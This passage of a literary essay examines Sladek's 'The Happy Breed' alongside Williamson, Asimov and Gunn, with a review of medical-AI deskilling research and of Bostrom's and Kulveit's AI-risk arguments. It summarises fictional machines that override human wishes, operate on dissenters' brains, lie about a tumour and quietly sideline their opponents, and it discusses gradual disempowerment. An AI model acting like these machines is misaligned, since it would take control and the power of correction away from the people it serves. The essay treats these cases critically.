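Sladek's joke rests on the claim that using any tool means losing some freedom, which he attributes to Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930). The book supports this only loosely. Freud describes tools as artificial organs that have made man a kind of god, and remarks that inventions often meet needs that earlier inventions created. Without the railway, for example, his child would never have left town and he would not need a telephone to hear the child's voice. But he blames the loss of liberty mainly on law and social restraint.

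Sladek gives the example of the hand ax, which he thinks took away our ancestors' freedom to climb or walk on all fours. But they were walking upright nearly two million years before the earliest known hand axes. He also makes a point that doesn't depend on anatomy, which is that people lost "the freedom not to use the hand ax" and have now lost the freedom to do without computers. People could lose this kind of freedom because everyone else's use of a tool makes it impractical to refuse, or because they forget how to manage without it.

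Sladek predicted that "in a short time" physicians would depend "almost entirely upon machines for accurate diagnoses", and he saw no reason why progress wouldn't continue to mechanical doctors. Almost sixty years later, this is partly true. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews trials of AI in diagnosis. One system screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its reading. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. In most of the other trials, a clinician still made the final decision. Fifty physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with the help of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Those physicians depended on the machine much less than Sladek expected, and they might have scored higher on these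 cases if they had depended on it more.

Other doctors rely too much on AI. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have, so the results show that doctors can be misled but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

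The best-known evidence that doctors lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI to point out growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

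That is a large drop. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which the gain from using AI was 8.1 points. If both figures held in a clinic that used AI for half its patients, the net gain would be about one point. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and something other than AI may have changed over the winter. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

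A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. However, the apparent gain between the first and last phases almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change).

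The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, so it would not detect the problem if those were the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The experienced Norwegians got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that the effect needs more research and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

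So the evidence that doctors forget how to work without AI is still weak. The other way of losing the freedom to refuse a tool looks more likely. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44 percent. A hospital would find it hard to justify refusing that. Once it had reduced its staff to match, it could not easily go back, even if the remaining radiologists were all as skilled as before.

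## Williamson's humanoids, the charge of unoriginality and later readers

Algis Budrys, a novelist who reviewed books for *Galaxy*, criticized "The Happy Breed" in the April 1968 issue, calling it "not an exactly new idea, nor is it newly proposed" and adding that it did not "go to any new place". He suggested that it got into *Dangerous Visions* when Ellison "got desperate for material", which is hard to reconcile with Ellison's delight in the story.

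Readers in 1967 already knew stories about machines that looked after people too well. E. M. Forster had written one, "The Machine Stops", in 1909. The closest precedent is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction printed in July 1947 under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

### "With Folded Hands"

Underhill, who is behind on his loans, sells androids in the small town of Two Rivers. In this story, androids are big, clumsy household robots. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new building on a formerly vacant lot and, in its window, a small, graceful black robot with blind steel eyes. It is one of a new type called humanoids. Their name plates carry their orders, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which they call the Prime Directive. One great brain on the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away, runs them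 all.

The humanoids arrive as salesmen and offer every household a free trial, then ask the owner to sign over all property in exchange for complete service. Underhill refuses, but his business fails anyway. One of his own salesmen quits because his new humanoid tells him he doesn't need to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans, humanoid cashiers soon file for his bankruptcy, and a humanoid bulldozes his shop. Meanwhile, his wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial and loves it.

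Then the humanoids start taking things away. Underhill cannot open a door or a window in his rebuilt house, or turn on a tap, because somebody might fall or drown. Aurora loses her stove, her needles and her car. She also loses her novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her candy, because extra weight shortens life. Their son loses his football and skates, and a humanoid brings him back when he runs away. Their daughter, who wanted to be a great musician, gives up the violin because her humanoid teachers play so well that she sees no point in practicing.

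The Underhills' lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discovery of a new physical force had led to a war that ruined Wing IV. In the version Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time* (1966), Sledge explains that he had lost faith in people and wanted machines "able to save men from themselves". He built the central brain so that nobody could tamper with its directive.

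Sledge was proud of it until a man broke into his office and tried to kill him. The humanoids then told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis to be happy. When Sledge next saw the attacker, the man was grinning in a hospital bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids. Sledge toured the planet and found people with nothing to do. The humanoids had banned science and most active sports, rationed alcohol and put every means of suicide out of reach. When he tried to rewrite the directive, they removed him by force.

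Sledge's one advantage is an old rule that keeps the humanoids out of his rooms unless he invites them. On a kitchen table, he and Underhill build a device to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the brain. They switch it on and nothing happens. A humanoid breaks the lock and explains that the brain has known about the project all along. The brain has a shield against the beam, and it let them finish because it wants to use the reaction as a source of power. With that power the humanoids can serve people "on every world of every star".

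Sledge collapses and gives up his immunity so that the humanoids will treat him. The next day he lies in the hospital with a bandaged head and folded hands, and thinks whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job. A humanoid says it has removed a tumor that caused hallucinations, including an "irrational belief that he did not like the Prime Directive". Underhill knows this is a lie. He is terrified, and on the drive home he insists that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and folds his hands on his knees.

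Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb in mind. In a 1991 interview he also traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a ranch in the mountains of Mexico. The place terrified his mother, who kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them.

Williamson reworked the idea, with a different inventor and setting, as a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), in which a band of people with psychic powers resists the machines. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of a 1996 edition containing both works, finds "a more hopeful complexion" in the novel. That hope is doubtful, because the hero accepts the humanoids only after a machine has worked on his mind.

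### What the two stories share, and where they differ

Budrys was right about the basic idea, and the resemblances extend to small details. The humanoids confiscate Aurora's candy for the same reason that Sladek's MED 8 approves of an affair that will make Wattleigh thinner. When Underhill asks bitterly whether he may have a set of wooden blocks, a humanoid answers that wood is hard and splinters, and offers him plastic ones. Sladek's engineer does end up on the floor with blocks.

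The stories differ more over who gives the machines their power. Williamson puts most of the blame on one guilty inventor, Sledge, and a reader can imagine that a wiser Sledge would have written a better directive. His humanoids would take over whether or not anyone welcomed them. "You have no choice, really," one tells Underhill. Sladek's story has no inventor to blame, only a public eager to become patients, which makes his version more uncomfortable and probably more realistic.

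The machines' orders differ too. The humanoids' Prime Directive is to serve, obey and protect, and protection takes priority whenever these conflict. A humanoid will still phone a doctor if Underhill tells it to, but it will not leave his house or let him keep his tools. Nobody can change the directive, and Sledge's tragedy is that he cannot correct his own mistake. Sladek never quotes an order, and his Machines' norm drifts without anyone deciding to change it.

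Dissenters fare worse in Williamson's story, at least at first. The humanoids cut the dangerous knowledge out of Sledge's brain within a day. Underhill, whose mind is intact, must act happy for the rest of his life because the humanoids watch him constantly. Jim's club in "The Happy Breed" meets undisturbed because the treatment has already made its members harmless.

Sladek's Machines turn adults into children, whereas Williamson's humanoids only treat them like children, leaving them with an intelligence they have no use for. Sledge suspects that the humanoids have given the whole race an inferiority complex by outdoing everyone at swimming, chess, singing and archaeology. Sladek's Machines avoid that mistake by letting Wattleigh win at chess. This is kinder than what happens to Williamson's girl with the violin, but unlike her, Wattleigh doesn't know how well he plays.

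### Gunn and Asimov

James E. Gunn's *The Joy Makers* (1961), assembled from magazine stories of 1954 and 1955, covers some of the same ground. In it, a business that sells happiness grows into a movement, and happiness becomes law. By the end, most people lie cocooned in life-support systems, living on artificial dreams. The book is a precedent for both Sladek's citizens, whose only duty is to be happy, and his bottled patients. An even older precedent for the bottles is "The City of the Living Dead" (1930) by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt. Gunn's sleepers get a life of pleasant dreams in exchange for their freedom, but Sladek gives no sign that anybody in a bottle is dreaming.

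Isaac Asimov was much friendlier to the idea of benevolent control. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052. They seem to be making small errors that harm members of a society that opposes them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow one to come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole, and they sideline their opponents to keep preventing wars and shortages.

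The head of the world government is horrified, but Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful. She argues that people never controlled their future, because economic forces and the struggle for resources always did. Asimov makes this serious argument easier to accept by limiting what the Machines do. Their opponents may lose influence or a good position, but they keep their minds and private lives. Calvin also has to trust that the Machines' idea of what is good for humanity will stay sound. Sladek's moving norm is a good reason to doubt this, since MEDCENTRAL can meet its standard perfectly after the standard has become worthless.

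### What Sladek added

The medical setting is partly new, since Williamson had already written a machine that calls dissent a symptom. But his humanoid is lying about the tumor, and Underhill knows it, whereas the diagnosis in Sladek's story is sincere. James really does drink too much, Marya really did try to drown herself, and a doctor would want to help both of them. Hardly anyone would agree with a robot that confiscates a sewing needle, but Sladek's reader agrees with the first treatments, or at least with the reasons for them, and has to work out when to stop agreeing.

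The prose also declines in Daniel Keyes's famous earlier story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), which consists of progress reports by a man whose spelling and grammar improve and then deteriorate with his intelligence. Sladek varies this slightly by extending the decline to a third-person narrator, whom readers would expect to be unaffected. Keyes's hero can see what he is losing and grieve over it, but Sladek's patients mostly can't, so the reader has to grieve for them.

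Budrys was right that the premise was old, but the shifting norm is Sladek's best claim to originality. The machines in Williamson, Gunn and Asimov pursue roughly the same aim from beginning to end. The shifting norm also leads to a new kind of ending. At the end of "With Folded Hands" the humanoids still have a universe of people to guard, whereas MEDCENTRAL completes its work and switches itself off, after curing the last people who could have told it that something was wrong.

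### Other readers

Later critics were kinder, though brief. In a 2003 review of *Maps*, a volume of Sladek's uncollected work, for the website Infinity Plus, Graham Sleight called the story "fine and cutting". Keith Brooke, reviewing *The Steam-Driven Boy* for the same site in 2006, found the story "grimly dystopian" and took it as evidence that Sladek was "a true satirist". "Satirist" seems right and suggests an answer to Budrys, since satire usually works on familiar material, and Sladek's jokes about Happiness Jobs and bowdlerized Dickens do not need a new premise.

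The 2019 blog post *"The Happy Breed" (1967)* raises a more interesting objection. It praises the story's clarity and grants that the Machines go too far, but expresses weariness with fiction in which bliss always turns out to be a trap. "Please give me bliss and utopia", it concludes, and the problems can wait until afterward. It also points out, fairly, that losing the freedom to drink raw milk or go out barefoot is not a great loss.

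The blogger's attitude is reasonable for most improvements. People accepted anesthetics and central heating before they knew every drawback, and they would have been foolish to wait. But the plan depends on still being able to work on the problems later, and Sladek's patients lose that ability. Someone could safely accept the bliss only if it left their judgment intact, or if they could stop it after a trial period without needing much judgment.

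The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Leisure* classifies the story under "technologically supported total escapism", alongside Arthur C. Clarke's "The Lion of Comarre" (1949) and John D. MacDonald's "Spectator Sport" (1950). The label fits the handover, when people flock to become patients, and partly fits Jim, with a comic book over his eyes. It does not fit Wattleigh, who wants to swim, write letters and read all of Dickens. The Machines keep him away from reality, though he is not trying to escape it.

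According to the same entry, in most such stories escapists should be brought back to reality "whether they like it or not", by rescuers who need not be too scrupulous. Sladek reverses this by having unscrupulous rescuers take people out of reality regardless of their wishes, and nobody brings them back.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry also argues that science fiction writers have largely failed to imagine good uses for unlimited free time, a complaint that is harder for Sladek to answer. Among his patients, only Marya has a good use for her time, her painting, and the treatment ends it. Sladek might have made a stronger case by giving her a few more scenes, which would have shown that the problem was the treatment and not the leisure.

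### The story and writing on AI

Scholars and AI researchers have seldom cited "The Happy Breed". Since 1967 it has been discussed mostly in reviews, reference entries and blog posts. Williamson's story has held public attention for much longer. NBC adapted it for radio in 1950, and in 2024 the novelist Robert Silverberg called it "probably the best story ever written about robots" in an essay that compared the humanoids to Tesla's Optimus robot. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the film *WALL-E* when he warned that people might hand over so much to machines that they lost the ability to run their own civilization.

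A famous passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) nevertheless comes very close to Sladek's afterword. Bostrom discusses "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In his example, a machine told to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. Sladek had proposed the same electrode in 1967. There is no evidence that Bostrom had read him, and both men could have taken the idea from the well-known experiments on rats.

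Bostrom improves on Sladek's genie by adding that the machine may understand that we did not mean electrodes and use them anyway, because its goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant. Sladek's word "literal-minded" suggests that the machine misunderstands us, which a cleverer machine would avoid. On Bostrom's account, a cleverer machine might only find the electrode sooner. By that standard, the Therapeutic Environment Machines are inefficient. They spend years on Queen Anne furniture, ballads and a mechanical dog when an electrode would be enough, which is one more sign that they are not simply maximizing happiness.

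The slowness makes the story a closer match for a more recent worry. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and voters. If AI does more and more of the work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to make demands of them. Each step may look sensible at the time, but the combined effect may be impossible to reverse.

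Sladek compresses this into the handover of 1985. Three years later, Jim's club has nothing to bargain with. It can't threaten a strike, because nobody needs its members' work, and it has no official to petition or vote out.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop looking after people they no longer need. In "The Happy Breed" the Machines don't need people either, but they keep looking after them, and this care is how the patients end up in bottles. Sladek's future therefore avoids the neglect that the 2025 argument predicts, but it has the same weakness, because the patients cannot refuse what the system gives them.
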